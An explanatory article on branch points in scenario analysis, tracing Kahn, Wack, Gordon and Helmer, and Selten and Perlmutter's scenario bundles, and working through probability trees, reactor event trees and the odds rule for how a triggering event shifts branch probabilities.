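# Branch points in scenario analysis: how small triggering events shift the probabilities of alternative futures

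## What a branch point is and where the idea comes from

Scenario analysis is a family of methods for describing several ways the future could unfold, whereas an ordinary forecast gives one. American military strategists developed it in the 1950s, and companies and governments later adopted it. Each scenario describes one possible course of events, and a branch point, or fork, is where one course separates from another. At some forks one branch is far more likely than the rest, but where the branches are close to equally likely, a single further event can change which one is most probable.

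A traveller with a noon flight takes a morning train, which runs on time or late, and then catches the flight or misses it. Each of these is a fork, which is a point in a modelled process from which two or more continuations, or branches, are possible but only one can happen. A path is one sequence of branches through the forks, such as "train late, flight caught". An end state is the situation to which a path leads. The journey has four paths but only two end states, on the plane or still in the terminal, because the traveller can catch or miss the flight whether or not the train is late. The word "modelled" matters because a model can leave out real possibilities, as this one leaves out the railway cancelling the train.

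### Probability, conditional probability and odds

Suppose the traveller has made this journey 100 times. The train was late on 40 mornings, and on 20 of those the traveller missed the flight. On the 60 mornings when the train ran on time, the traveller missed the flight 6 times. So the probability of a late train is 40/100, or 0.4, and the probability of a missed flight is 26/100, or 0.26.

A conditional probability is the probability of one event given that another has happened, so it is calculated using only the cases in which that other event happened. If a train is late on 40 of 100 mornings and a traveller misses a flight on 20 of those 40, the probability of missing the flight given a late train is 20/40, or 0.5. If the traveller also misses the flight on 6 of the 60 mornings when the train is punctual, the probability given a punctual train is 6/60, or 0.1. The order of the events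 matters, because the probability that the train was late given a missed flight is 20/26, or about 0.77.

Two events are independent when learning about one leaves the probability of the other unchanged. If it rains at the destination on 30 percent of days, whether or not the train is late, then rain and a late train are independent, and the probability of both is 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. Multiplying the probabilities this way gives the wrong answer when the events affect each other. For a late train (0.4) and a missed flight (0.26), it gives about 0.10, but the true probability of both is 0.20.

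The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen. A probability of 0.5 means odds of 1, and 0.75 means odds of 3. The traveller's odds of missing the flight start at 0.26/0.74, or about 0.35. News that the train is late raises them to 1, which multiplies them by about 2.8, a factor called the odds multiplier. Forecasters like odds because they have no upper limit, whereas doubling a probability of 0.6 gives 1.2, which is impossible. In an example from *Cross-Impact Method* (1994), by the American forecaster Theodore Gordon, an event's probability rises from 0.50 to 0.75 once another event occurs, which triples its odds. The same tripling would raise a probability of 0.02 only to about 0.06. This is why near-even forks, whose branches have roughly equal probability, get so much attention.

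There are too few comparable past cases to calculate the probability of a war or an oil shock by counting. Gordon instead imagines 100 futures, and an event with a 60 percent chance happens in 60 of them. This kind of probability, which statisticians call Bayesian, states how strongly someone expects an event given what they know now, and they revise it as news arrives.

### Herman Kahn's branching points

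Herman Kahn was a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, a California research institute that advised the US Air Force. In the 1950s Kahn wrote out alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union. These persuaded the Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to many different outcomes, according to Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*

Kahn (1967), in *The Use of Scenarios*, defined a scenario as an attempt to describe a "hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged", so it includes both a path and its end state. Kahn thought that writing a scenario at length gives the analyst a feel for "the branching points dependent upon critical choices" and that the analyst can then explore the branches one after another. Kahn's branching points are mostly decisions that governments make in a crisis.

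Much of the benefit of scenarios came from their detail. An analyst who thinks only in abstractions never works through a particular crisis, because no one set of details seems worth the effort. Kahn argued that working closely through a few arbitrarily chosen cases teaches a great deal. Analysts can also use such cases as substitutes for historical examples where real ones are scarce, or to explore how a past crisis such as Suez might have ended differently.

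Critics objected that scenarios could be so unrealistic that they misled people. Kahn replied that a scenario is not a tool for prediction, and that nobody can be sure it departs from a reality that hasn't happened yet. That reply alone would excuse any scenario, but Kahn accepted that particular scenarios could deserve the criticism. A good one had to start from a reasonable version of the present and have its decision-makers act in character. Kahn also warned against including only the most probable behaviour, since much of what has happened would have seemed implausible beforehand.

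Kahn ranked futures by rough likelihood, without assigning numerical probabilities. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, describes the charts that Kahn's Hudson Institute began showing in 1966. They centred on a "Standard World", in which thirteen existing trends continued without surprises. The institute also charted variations it considered less likely, in which the world became more integrated, more inward-looking or more disordered. Yet Kahn added that thirty-three years without surprises would be very surprising.

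### Pierre Wack and the scenario as a story

Pierre Wack, an economist who ran the business environment division of Royal Dutch/Shell's planning department from 1971 to 1981, brought Kahn's method into the oil business. Wack's *Scenarios* (1985) begins by arguing that forecasts are often right because tomorrow usually resembles today, so managers trust them until they fail in a major shift. Wack did not think better forecasting would solve this problem.

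In an early attempt at scenarios, planners at Shell's French company combined two uncertainties, whether natural gas would be plentiful and whether France would liberalise its oil market, into four scenarios. Each scenario led to an obvious strategy, but the four strategies contradicted one another. Wack came to regard all such exercises, including the common one of supposing that oil might cost either $20 or $40 a barrel, as first-generation scenarios, which helped planners ask better questions but could not guide a decision.

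Wack added a distinction between predetermined elements and real uncertainties. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Benares several days later, because its cause has already occurred. Planners can use this distinction at a branch point to check whether all the branches are really open. Shell's planners compared each oil-producing country's reserves with its ability to spend more oil money. No country had plenty of both, so none had both the means and the motive to keep raising output as consumers expected. A future of plentiful oil therefore required what the planners called three miracles. By 1973 they were drawing the future as a river with that branch dammed off and rapids ahead. Beyond the rapids, the open question was whether governments would leave matters to the market or intervene.

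Scenarios were intended to change how managers saw the world, and Wack judged them by whether they did. Millett reports that Wack wanted interpretative stories and thought probabilities would make scenarios look like the forecasts they were meant to replace. Napier Collyns, a Shell colleague, recalled Wack calling probability analysis "an enemy to thinking".

Wack's own account is less strict than that. He refused to put a number on a whole scenario, but he described one family of scenarios as the most likely outcome and was willing to use numbers to rule out a branch. He reports an estimate by Shell's exploration staff of a 30 percent chance of finding the necessary reserves in each oil province, with only a very small chance of finding them in all the provinces at once. This follows if the outcomes are independent, since with just three provinces the chance is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or under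 3 percent.

According to Millett, Wack, and Ian Wilson at General Electric, also shifted the meaning of "scenario" from Kahn's sequence of events towards the end state, whatever steps produced it. Wilson's team at first gave probabilities to its four futures for the American consumer market, but Wilson dropped the practice after joining the research institute SRI International, which worked closely with Shell. Peter Schwartz, who had learned the method at SRI and Shell, spread it further through the consultancy Global Business Network and a popular book.

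### Gordon, Helmer and the numbered event

Theodore Gordon and the RAND researcher Olaf Helmer also worked in Kahn's circle but took the opposite approach. Their *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (1964) starts from the fact that governments plan ten to fifty years ahead whether or not anyone can foresee that far. Since such plans rest on intuition, they thought the intuitions of experts should at least be collected systematically. They used the Delphi technique, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and then reconsider. Keeping the experts apart was meant to limit the influence of persuasive talkers. Six panels, with 82 participants in total, went through four rounds.

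In one result, the panel's median probability of another major war was 10 percent within ten years and 25 percent within twenty-five. Unlike a story about the future, figures like these let us calculate probabilities that the panel was not asked to estimate. If we treat the two medians as one person's forecast and imagine 100 futures, war comes in 10 of them during the first decade and in 15 more during the following fifteen years. If the first decade passes peacefully, 90 futures remain, and the chance of war in the next fifteen years is 15/90, about 17 percent.

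In 1966 the two men designed a card game called *Future* for Kaiser Aluminum. Each card carried an event and its probability, and a roll of a twenty-sided die settled whether the event happened. If it did, the player turned the card over and found instructions to raise or lower the probabilities of other events. Cross-impact analysis, which sets out such effects in a table, grew out of this game.

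Like Kahn, Gordon and Helmer did not claim that they could predict the future. By "forecasting" they meant mapping out possible futures. Harvard Business Review's *Living in the Futures* (2013) nonetheless distinguishes the American approach by its emphasis on probability, and contrasts it with a French approach, begun by Gaston Berger and Bertrand de Jouvenel, that asked what should happen. This description of the American approach fits Gordon and Helmer much better than it fits Kahn. Crawford, in *A Comprehensive Scenario Intervention Typology*, sorts the schools more usefully into those based on plausibility (Wack's), preference (the French) and probability.

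### The argument over probabilities

Both camps acknowledged that forecasts had failed. Helmer (1977), in *The Utility of Long-Term Forecasting*, conceded that forecasters had missed the 1973 oil embargo, and Wack opened his case for scenarios with similar failures. They also partly agreed on the remedy, since both wanted to separate what is truly uncertain from what only looks uncertain.

Millett lists four main objections that Wack's followers make to assigning probabilities to scenarios. First, managers who learn which scenario is most likely will plan for that one, even though an unlikely scenario may pose the greatest threat. Second, a probability implies a precision that nobody has. Third, forecasts extend trends and miss breaks in them. Fosbrook cites a Shell planner's complaint that growth forecasts had led energy companies to overinvest in chemicals and nuclear power in the 1960s.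 Fourth, a team can usually agree that a story is plausible but rarely on how probable it is, so assigning probabilities undermines the shared understanding the exercise was meant to build.

Helmer replied to the charge of false precision that planners who receive no forecasts rely on their own, perhaps without ever putting them into words. Stating a probability of 60 percent also makes clear that the event may well not happen, which pushes planners to prepare for both cases. As evidence that experts can produce such numbers, Helmer cited a survey of earlier Delphi forecasts in which about 60 percent of the events given a 60 percent chance had occurred. The survey appeared in 1970 and compared studies from 1964 and 1969, so it can have tested only a few years of outcomes and provides little evidence about the accuracy of forecasts for decades ahead.

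Millett also argues from experience that teams told to treat all scenarios equally drift towards the ones they find most interesting, which tend to flatter the company's culture and hopes. Asking for a probability makes people defend that preference and separate the future they want from the one they expect. These probabilities come from judgement, so the objection about extending past trends does not apply to them. Millett has run more than 100 scenario projects, mostly with probability software he helped to develop, so he is well informed but has a stake in the answer. He recommends using probabilities when there is time and money for the analysis and managers are comfortable with numbers.

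Treating all scenarios as equally likely is itself a probability judgement. If four equally likely scenarios cover every possibility, each has a 25 percent chance. The forum post *Scenario planning* notes that Schwartz is among the writers who recommend choosing scenarios of roughly equal probability.

A better argument for Wack's side is that scenarios do not cover every possibility. The probabilities at a fork must add up to 1, which requires a complete list of branches, and three or four stories about the world in twenty years leave most possibilities out. Derbyshire (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, accepts that probability has this weakness but argues that plausibility shares it, because people judge both in much the same way, by drawing on what has happened before. If so, refusing to assign probabilities does not by itself make people more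 open to surprises.

Whether numerical probabilities are worth having depends on the decision. If one plan does tolerably well in every scenario, a company can adopt it without estimating which scenario is more likely. If the best plan for one future would be ruinous in another, the choice depends on how likely each future is. Shell's planners faced this problem when they wrote two "phantom" scenarios, in which the oil disruption came 5 or 15 years late, to measure how much the company would regret having prepared too soon. Regret measures only the size of a mistake, so to weigh one regret against another, a planner also needs some idea of how likely each is. Numerical probabilities are also hard to avoid when studying how small events affect branch points, since without them one can say that an event made a branch more likely but not whether the change was large enough to act on. *Plausibility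 and probability in scenario planning*, a survey of how planners have used both words, recommends combining the two rather than choosing between them.

### Two meanings of "trigger"

Writers on scenarios use "trigger" in two senses. In the first, a trigger is an event that makes other events more or less likely. Helmer used the word this way when he wrote that the oil embargo triggered a sudden awareness of the energy crisis, and the cards in the *Future* game work the same way. In the second, used by planners who design policies to change over time, a trigger is a level fixed in advance at which a prepared response starts. For the traveller, a signal failure on the line at eight o'clock is a trigger in the first sense because it makes a missed flight more probable. A rule made the night before, to take a taxi if the departure board shows a delay of more than fifteen minutes, sets a trigger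 in the second sense, and it changes no probabilities until the traveller acts on it.

The signal failure is a triggering event, a single event that changes the probabilities at one or more forks. The delay on the board is a signpost, which the traveller watches to learn which branch the morning is following, and the fifteen-minute mark is its action threshold. A triggering event can occur without anyone observing it, and a signpost can cross its action threshold through slow drift, without a single event causing it.

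## How a scenario tree is built and its probabilities computed

To work out how far a triggering event shifts the probabilities of different futures, a planner needs starting probabilities, and a scenario tree is the standard way to get them. The tree consists of forks in time order, and each branch has a probability conditional on the branches before it. The steps for building one are much the same for a government as for a nuclear reactor, so an invented country can illustrate them.

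### A tree for one government's year

Suppose a foreign company wants to know whether a country's coalition government will still be in office at the end of the year. The company's planner first sets this question and time horizon, because they determine which events belong in the tree. Over one year, this spring's budget vote matters a great deal and population ageing hardly at all.

The planner then chooses the forks. An event belongs in the tree if its outcome is still open and different outcomes would lead to different answers. The law requires a vote on the budget by June, so the vote is what Wack called a predetermined element, and only its result is a fork. If the budget passes, the coalition may last the year or collapse. If it fails, the government must resign, and either an early election or a caretaker government follows. The planner puts the forks in time order and can then judge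 each one by what people will know when they reach it.

The branches at a fork must be exclusive and exhaustive, so that exactly one of them happens. Everyday labels often don't meet this condition. For example, "caretaker government" and "early election" overlap, because a caretaker government commonly runs a country until an early election. The planner can separate them by defining "early election" as a vote held before the year ends, and "caretaker government" as a temporary cabinet in office at the end of the year, with no election held by then.

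The next step is to assign a probability to each branch. The budget passes with probability 0.5. If it passes, the coalition lasts the year with probability 0.6 and collapses with probability 0.4. If it fails, the election and the caretaker government each have probability 0.5. The 0.6 is conditional on the budget passing, so the coalition's overall chance of lasting the year is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3.

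Conditional figures like these often come from judgement. *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks* (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) describes three workshops in which subject experts and highly skilled forecasters estimated how likely escalation would be in specific, hypothetical crises that policymakers might face. Other exercises estimate the chance that anyone uses a nuclear weapon over a period of years. Estimates like those from the workshops go on the later branches of a tree, and calculating the overall risk would also require estimating how likely each crisis is to occur.

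Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the probability of the whole path.

| Path | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Budget passes, coalition lasts the year | 0.5 × 0.6 | 0.30 |
| Budget passes, coalition collapses | 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.20 |
| Budget fails, early election | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Budget fails, caretaker government | 0.5 × 0.5 | 0.25 |

Of 100 imagined futures, the budget passes in 50, and the coalition lasts the year in 30 of those 50, so that path has a probability of 0.3. The probabilities of the four paths add up to 1, which checks the arithmetic but not the judgements behind it.

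Where several paths share an end state, the planner adds their probabilities. The company asked only whether the coalition would still be in office. On three of the four paths it is not, so the probability that it is out of office is 0.20 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.70. The coalition survives on the most probable single path, so a manager who looked only at that path would prepare for the less likely outcome.

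Finally, the planner groups the paths into a few scenarios according to what the company cares about. If the budget contains a new tax on its products, the two paths on which the budget passes belong together, with a combined probability of 0.50. If the company is waiting for a minister to sign a permit, the useful division is between the path on which the coalition lasts and the other three.

### Why detailed paths are improbable

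If every fork splits evenly in two, each path through *n* forks has a probability of 1/2ⁿ. After ten such forks there are 1,024 paths, each with a probability below 0.1 percent. When forks are uneven, the probability of the most likely path also shrinks with each fork, but more slowly. If one branch has a probability of 0.8 at each of ten forks, the path that takes that branch every time has a probability of 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.11.

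A long, detailed scenario is therefore improbable even when it is the most probable one of its length, and its low probability is no reason to discard it. Path probabilities also depend on how finely the planner draws the tree. Suppose the planner splits the path on which the coalition lasts according to whether the finance minister stays, with even chances. The two new paths have a probability of 0.15 each, so the early election and the caretaker government, at 0.25 each, become the most probable paths, even though the probability that the coalition lasts is still 0.30. It is therefore safer to compare end states, or groups of paths, than single paths.

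The number of probabilities to estimate grows as fast as the number of paths. A full tree of ten yes-or-no events contains 1,023 forks, each of which needs its own conditional probability. Nobody can estimate that many carefully, so planners leave out forks that do not affect the question and end a path once it settles the answer. The budget tree has only three forks because each outcome of the budget vote needed only one more.

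### Sociovision and divergence mapping

*The current state of scenario development* (Bishop, Hines and Collins, 2007) catalogues 23 scenario techniques in eight categories, one of which covers sequences of events. The budget tree is a probability tree, the basic form in that category. A decision tree looks the same, but its branches are choices the planner can make. According to Bishop and colleagues, risk managers use probability trees when several risks could occur in the same period.

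Sociovision takes a finished probability tree and groups branches with a common character into one scenario. The branches might all be driven by one stakeholder, for example, or all be futures that people would prefer. In the budget tree, a junior coalition partner that wants to leave the government might cause both the collapse after the budget and the early election. Together these two paths form a scenario in which the junior partner breaks away, with a probability of 0.45. This scenario is more probable than a lasting coalition, although neither path is on its own.

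Divergence mapping, which the futurist Willis Harman described in 1976, produces scenarios without first building a tree. Participants brainstorm up to 22 events that could change the future and place them on a fan with four arcs, each standing for a later period than the one before. They then link earlier events to later ones in plausible sequences, and each sequence is the storyline of a scenario. A full tree of 22 yes-or-no events would have more than four million paths, so the map is a practical way to find a few worth describing. But brainstormed events need not be mutually exclusive or exhaustive, so the planner cannot calculate a storyline's probability from the map alone.

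### Event trees for reactors and volcanoes

Severe nuclear reactor accidents have been too rare for engineers to estimate their frequency by counting them. To address this, the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Accident Definition and Use of Event Trees* (1975), an appendix to its Reactor Safety Study, adapted the decision trees used in business analysis. The study team called the adapted version an "event tree" because reactor safety systems are largely automatic, so an accident involves few decisions.

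An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a break in a pipe that carries cooling water to the reactor core. Each fork after that represents the success or failure of a safety function that should limit the damage. After a pipe break, the plant has to shut down the nuclear reaction, cool the core in an emergency mode, remove radioactive material from the air inside the containment building, and carry heat out of that building. These four functions give at most 2⁴ = 16 paths, or accident sequences. Analysts then delete the physically impossible paths. For instance, electric pumps cannot cool the core if the plant has lost all electric power, so analysts delete any path that combines a total loss of power with cooling by those pumps.

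Every probability in such a tree is conditional on the initiating event, so analysts multiply it by how often that event occurs. If a certain pipe break happened once in 10,000 years of operation and emergency cooling then failed one time in 100, the combination would happen once in a million years. Conventional safety analysis specified a minimum performance for the safety systems and did not consider what would happen if they failed completely. The 1975 study allowed for every failure and assigned each one a probability. Most sequences were too improbable to matter, and a major part of the work was finding the few that accounted for most of the risk.

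The International Atomic Energy Agency's current safety guide, *SSG-3 (Rev. 1)* (2024), contains a stricter version of nearly every step in the budget example. The horizon is the period for which the safety systems must keep working, often 24 or 48 hours. The end states are core damage and a safe, stable plant, and analysts must define both in advance. Because equipment can work partially, analysts set a success criterion, such as the number of backup pumps that must run, which turns a range of performance into two exclusive branches. Initiating events must not overlap either. If analysts model power cuts caused by storms separately, they must leave them out of the general category of power cuts to avoid counting the same risk twice.

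Volcanologists build event trees for restless volcanoes in a similar way. The forks typically concern whether rising magma is causing the unrest, whether an eruption follows, how large it is, and whether ash or hot gas reaches a particular town. These are stages in a natural process, whereas most forks in a reactor tree concern whether equipment works. Volcanologists also recalculate the probabilities as new measurements arrive, often within days.

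### Trees for choosing a series of decisions

In stochastic programming, a branch of mathematical optimisation, scenario trees are used to choose what to do. For example, the operator of a large battery sees a new electricity price every hour and must decide whether to charge, sell or wait. Each decision can depend on the prices so far but not on later ones. Prices can take any value, so the number of possible price histories is infinite. Analysts replace them with a finite tree by grouping similar histories into one point, where the operator must make the same decision for all of them. As in other scenario trees, the branches have conditional probabilities.

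Grouping price histories can make decisions worse. Suppose two equally likely histories share a point in the tree. After the first, selling is best and waiting costs €4 more. After the second, waiting is best and selling costs €10 more. Any shared decision will be wrong half the time, and the better one is to wait, with an expected loss of €2. Bruneel, Schuurmans and Patrinos (2026), in *Regret-Based Scenario-Tree Construction for Multistage Stochastic Programs with Deterministic Constraints*, call this loss the regret at that point. They proved that the total loss from using a simplified tree equals the sum of these regrets, each weighted by the probability of reaching its point. The proof covers problems in which uncertainty affects costs but not which decisions are possible.

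Most methods for building such trees try to match the statistics of the original uncertainty. Bruneel and colleagues instead group histories to keep estimated regret small, using estimates a program learned from data beforehand. In experiments on energy storage and production planning, their trees gave better results than trees of the same size built by sampling or by statistical distance. The same reasoning applies to much simpler trees. If the company in the budget example would respond identically to an early election and a caretaker government, merging the two would not worsen its decisions, even if they differ politically.

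### Selten and Perlmutter's scenario bundles

The trees so far treat each fork as a chance event, but many political forks are choices by people who are thinking about how others will respond. Game theory, the mathematical study of such choices, offers another way to work through a tree. Reinhard Selten, a German economist who shared the 1994 Nobel prize for work in game theory, and Amos Perlmutter, a political scientist who specialised in the Middle East, used it to create the scenario bundle method. They developed it during a conference at Bad Salzuflen in West Germany in October 1976, where eleven experts on politics, economics and military affairs analysed the Persian Gulf. Nakamura and Okada (1978) explain the procedure in detail in *国際関係の結果予測の展開形ゲーム* (roughly, "An extensive-form game for predicting outcomes in international relations").

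The experts began by listing 22 actors: eight states of the region, such as Iraq, Iran and Saudi Arabia; seven neighbouring states; four great powers, counting the European Community as one; and three non-state movements, including the Palestine Liberation Organization. They listed each actor's aims and fears and ranked them by importance. An aim is a desired solution to an unresolved political problem, concrete enough for an analyst to tell, after some change, whether the actor has come closer to it. A fear is the perception of a grave danger from hostile action or chance events. The experts also ranked the actors by military strength, recorded who would defend whom, and listed the coalitions that could realistically form. A coalition is any set of actors that might take one joint action, even once.

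A bundle starts from an initiating event, which can be an actor's own move or something that no actor controls, such as a revolution or the death of a ruler. An actor's opening move qualified only if its success would bring the actor closer to an aim or reduce a fear, and if that benefit would outweigh side effects such as a greater risk of attack. An actor could count on a third party to step in helpfully only if doing so suited the third party's own aims and fears. The experts rated the likelihood of uncontrolled events in words, from "hardly likely at all" to "at least a reasonable probability". They considered 46 opening moves and 13 uncontrolled events, and built bundles for the 14 of these that seemed plausible enough.

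From each starting point, the experts asked who would respond and what that actor could feasibly do, then who would respond to that action, and so on. A path ended when nobody had a feasible action or a reason to act. The experts also stopped developing a choice if the actor had an alternative that was better whatever happened afterwards.

In one bundle, the initiating event is that a stronger political position in the Gulf becomes one of Saudi Arabia's most important aims. Saudi Arabia can then take over the United Arab Emirates or refrain. If it takes them over, Saudi Arabia and Iran might sign a defence pact under which Iran tolerates the takeover, or Iran might intervene. The experts drew the pact as a joint decision by the two countries, followed by a decision by Iran alone if they failed to agree. If Iran intervened, the United States would decide whether to mediate.

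The analysts solved the tree by backward induction, working from the last decision to the first. They judged that the United States would prefer to mediate, so they removed the branch on which it stays away. Without a pact, Iran would then choose between doing nothing and an intervention followed by American mediation, and they judged that it would intervene. A joint action happens only if every member prefers it to what would follow otherwise. Both countries preferred the pact to an Iranian intervention and American mediation, so the pact was the predicted response. Saudi Arabia's first decision was therefore between taking over the Emirates with Iran's consent and leaving them alone.

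This procedure needs no numerical probabilities and no measure of how much an actor values an outcome. Analysts only have to say which of two outcomes an actor prefers, and they skip comparisons with outcomes they have already eliminated. Selten and Perlmutter avoided numbers because they knew of no reliable way to measure these quantities in international politics.

Nakamura and Okada proved that every bundle has exactly one solution of this kind. The analysts do not allow ties, so an actor at a final decision has one best choice. Each branch of the decision before it therefore leads to one known outcome, and again one choice is best. The same reasoning applies to every earlier decision, back to the start. A joint decision also has one best choice, because a coalition can either take its single action or not take it.

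A unique solution lets analysts see afterward where events departed from the prediction. The prediction is still only as accurate as the tree, and Nakamura and Okada discuss the objection that the actors may not all see the same game. They reply that chess masters cannot calculate a perfect game either, but choose well by working with a simplified picture of it. This comparison supports using simplified trees in general, but it does not answer the objection, because two chess players at least agree on the rules and on who is playing.

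### The most likely path and the most rational path

*Extended Scenario Bundle Analysis* (Pitz and Ferraz, 2026) restates Selten and Perlmutter's method formally so that software can carry it out. In it, "bundle" means a selected set of trees, whereas in 1976 it meant a single tree together with its starting event. The extended method also lets analysts put probabilities on the branches, so the same tree can yield two different predictions.

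The most likely path is the one with the highest product of conditional probabilities. Following the more probable branch at each fork can miss it. If the budget had a 0.55 chance of passing, followed by an even fork, each path on that side would have a probability of 0.55 × 0.5 = 0.275. If a failed budget led to an election with probability 0.9, that path would have a probability of 0.45 × 0.9 = 0.405. The software therefore works backwards from the last forks, finding the best continuation from each one and using those results to compare the branches at the fork before.

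The most rational path results when each actor makes the choice that backward induction identifies as best for it. In a worked example with four actors, Pitz and Ferraz show that this can leave one actor with its least preferred outcome. That actor's two favourite end states are not reached because the actors who control the forks leading to them prefer something else. In their illustration of the two paths, the paths happen to coincide, with a probability of 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56.

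In the budget tree, the most rational path differs from the most likely one once actors choose what happens at the forks. Suppose the junior coalition partner decides whether the budget passes and, if it does, whether the coalition lasts. If the budget fails, the president chooses between an election and a caretaker government. The junior partner, which is doing well in the polls, ranks an early election first, a lasting coalition second, a caretaker government third and a collapse after the budget last. The president prefers an election to a caretaker government. Working backwards, the president would call an election if the budget failed, and the junior partner would stay in the coalition if it passed. The junior partner prefers an election to a lasting coalition, so it votes the budget down. The most rational path is therefore a failed budget followed by an election, with a probability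 of 0.25, while the most likely path is still the lasting coalition, at 0.30.

Pitz and Ferraz read such a divergence as a sign of misperception, of commitments that actors cannot credibly make, or of pressure to escalate. It can equally mean that the analyst has misjudged the actors' preferences or the probabilities. In the example, a forecaster who gives the budget an even chance of passing evidently doubts that the junior partner will follow its ranking. The reason for that doubt is worth examining before choosing either path.

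The most rational path also depends on what the actors know. If the junior partner cannot tell what the president will do, Pitz and Ferraz require the analyst to choose a decision rule. Under a worst-case rule, the junior partner assumes that a failed budget would lead to a caretaker government. It prefers a lasting coalition to that, so it lets the budget pass. Under a rule that weighs outcomes by their probabilities, the choice depends on how likely the president is to call an election and how much more the junior partner wants one than the other outcomes. If a fork is an event that no actor controls, backward induction cannot settle it, and the analyst must assume a result to get a single path.

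One of their refinements combines the two approaches by turning preferences into probabilities. An actor chooses an option of value *U* with probability proportional to e^(λU), where λ measures how reliably the actor picks the better option. With λ = 0, the actor chooses at random. With λ = 1 and two options whose values differ by one unit, the actor picks the better one about 73 percent of the time. This method requires numerical values for the outcomes, which Selten and Perlmutter deliberately avoided.

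### Where trees go wrong

Omitted branches are the hardest fault to notice, because the probabilities of the remaining branches still add up to 1. The planner of the budget tree might forget that parliament could postpone the vote into the following year. If a postponement has a probability of 0.1 and the other branches keep their proportions, the probabilities of the four end states fall to 0.27, 0.18, 0.225 and 0.225. A branch labelled "other" covers such cases, but somebody still has to guess its probability.

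Reactor analysts search for missing initiating events by reviewing operating records, comparing lists from similar plants, and considering how each component could fail. The international guide calls for special effort with new designs, which have little or no operating history. Political analysts have no equivalent catalogue of initiating events. In the Nobel Prize interview *Reinhard Selten* (2004), Selten recalled that the experts at the 1976 conference all thought a revolution in Iran very unlikely.

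The branches in a tree also depend on thresholds that analysts set. In one of Pitz and Ferraz's examples, an opposition group can mobilise its supporters, which scores 2.5 for importance, or run an online campaign, which scores 1.8. With a threshold of 2, only the mobilisation enters the tree. Lowering the threshold to 1.5 adds the campaign. In the same example, new intelligence about the group adds a branch by making a government crackdown possible. Pitz and Ferraz recommend recording the two kinds of change separately, so that nobody mistakes a new threshold for new information about the world.

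Trees also give misleading probabilities when two forks share a cause that the analyst has not drawn. Suppose each of two safety systems fails one time in 100. Multiplying gives one chance in 10,000 that both fail. But if half of each system's failures come from the same power supply, which fails one time in 200, both systems fail together at least one time in 200, about fifty times as often. Multiplying is still correct if the second system's branch carries the probability that it fails given that the first has failed, which is about 0.5, instead of 0.01.

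The remedy is to draw the shared cause as its own fork, before the forks that depend on it. This is one reason the international guide lets analysts depart from time order. According to the guide, losing outside power and then all on-site alternating-current power has been a significant part of the total risk at a number of plants. Analysts can draw only the causes they have thought of. In *Physical Dependencies in Accident Sequence Analysis*, a progress report on work up to mid-1989, Siu, Acosta and Rasmussen wrote that conventional trees often could neither identify nor quantify the significant failures that depend on one another.

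A scenario tree has to put events in order, even when they have no fixed order. The order makes no difference to the result if only the combination matters. For the traveller with a noon flight, the joint probability of a late train and a missed flight is the same whether the tree begins with the train or the flight, although the branches are much easier to judge if it begins with the train. The order matters when it changes what follows. A scandal might sink the budget if it breaks before the vote, or end the coalition if it breaks afterwards. The planner can handle one such event with a fork whose branches are "before the vote", "after the vote" and "not this year". But five events that could come in any order have 120 possible orders, and a tree that included them all would be too large to be useful.

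For events that influence one another in no particular sequence, planners often use cross-impact analysis instead, a method that grew out of Gordon and Helmer's card game. As Bishop and colleagues describe it, a computer replaces the die and runs through the events many times. For ten events, the method needs a table of 10 initial probabilities and 90 conditional ones, one for each event given each of the others, while a full tree needs 1,023 probabilities. The table is smaller because it records only the effect of one event on another, so it cannot represent an event that matters only when two others have already happened.

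## How one added event changes the probabilities

In the budget tree, the budget passes with probability 0.5, and the coalition lasts the year with probability 0.30. Suppose the finance minister resigns a few weeks before the vote. The planner judges that this halves the odds that the budget passes, and must then work out how much the rest of the forecast changes.

### The odds rule

The new odds equal the old odds times the odds multiplier. The budget's odds were 0.5/0.5 = 1, so they fall to 0.5. Dividing odds by one plus the odds turns them back into a probability, which here is 0.5/1.5, or 0.333. If *p* is the old probability and *m* the multiplier, the new probability is

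*p*′ = *mp* / (1 − *p* + *mp*)

The multiplier is how common the event is on one branch divided by how common it is on the other. For example, out of 300 possible futures, the budget might pass in 150 and fail in 150. The minister resigns in 20 of the futures where it passes and 40 of those where it fails, so a resignation is half as common where the budget passes, and the multiplier is 0.5. Once the minister has resigned, only those 60 futures remain possible, and the budget passes in 20 of them, or one third. An event that is equally common on both branches has a multiplier of 1 and doesn't change the probabilities, however dramatic it looks.

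The same multiplier has very different effects at different forks:

| Probability before | Odds before | Odds after halving | Probability after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.0204 | 0.0102 | 0.010 | −0.010 |
| 0.50 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.333 | −0.167 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 4.5 | 0.818 | −0.082 |
| 0.98 | 49 | 24.5 | 0.961 | −0.019 |

The reason is easiest to see with the natural logarithm of the odds, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Multiplying the odds by *m* adds ln *m* to this quantity, whatever its starting value. The slope of the log-odds is 1/*p* + 1/(1 − *p*), which equals 1/(*p*(1 − *p*)). For small effects, then,

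change in *p* ≈ *p*(1 − *p*) × ln *m*

The factor *p*(1 − *p*) is 0.25 at an even fork, 0.09 at 0.9 and about 0.02 at 0.98, so a small event shifts the probability at an even fork nearly three times as much as at 0.9 and about thirteen times as much as at 0.98. With a multiplier of 1.1, the formula gives a rise of 0.024 from 0.5, which matches the exact answer to three decimal places. It is less accurate for larger effects. For the halving at 0.9, it gives a fall of 0.062 instead of 0.082. When the effect is large, the most sensitive starting probability is also slightly away from 0.5. Halving the odds lowers a probability most when it starts at 0.586, from which it falls to 0.414.

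Near-even forks are also where a small event can change which branch is more likely. A branch with probability 0.55 has odds of 1.22, so an event that multiplies those odds by less than about 0.82 makes it the less likely branch. For a branch at 0.98, the event would have to divide the odds by more than 49.

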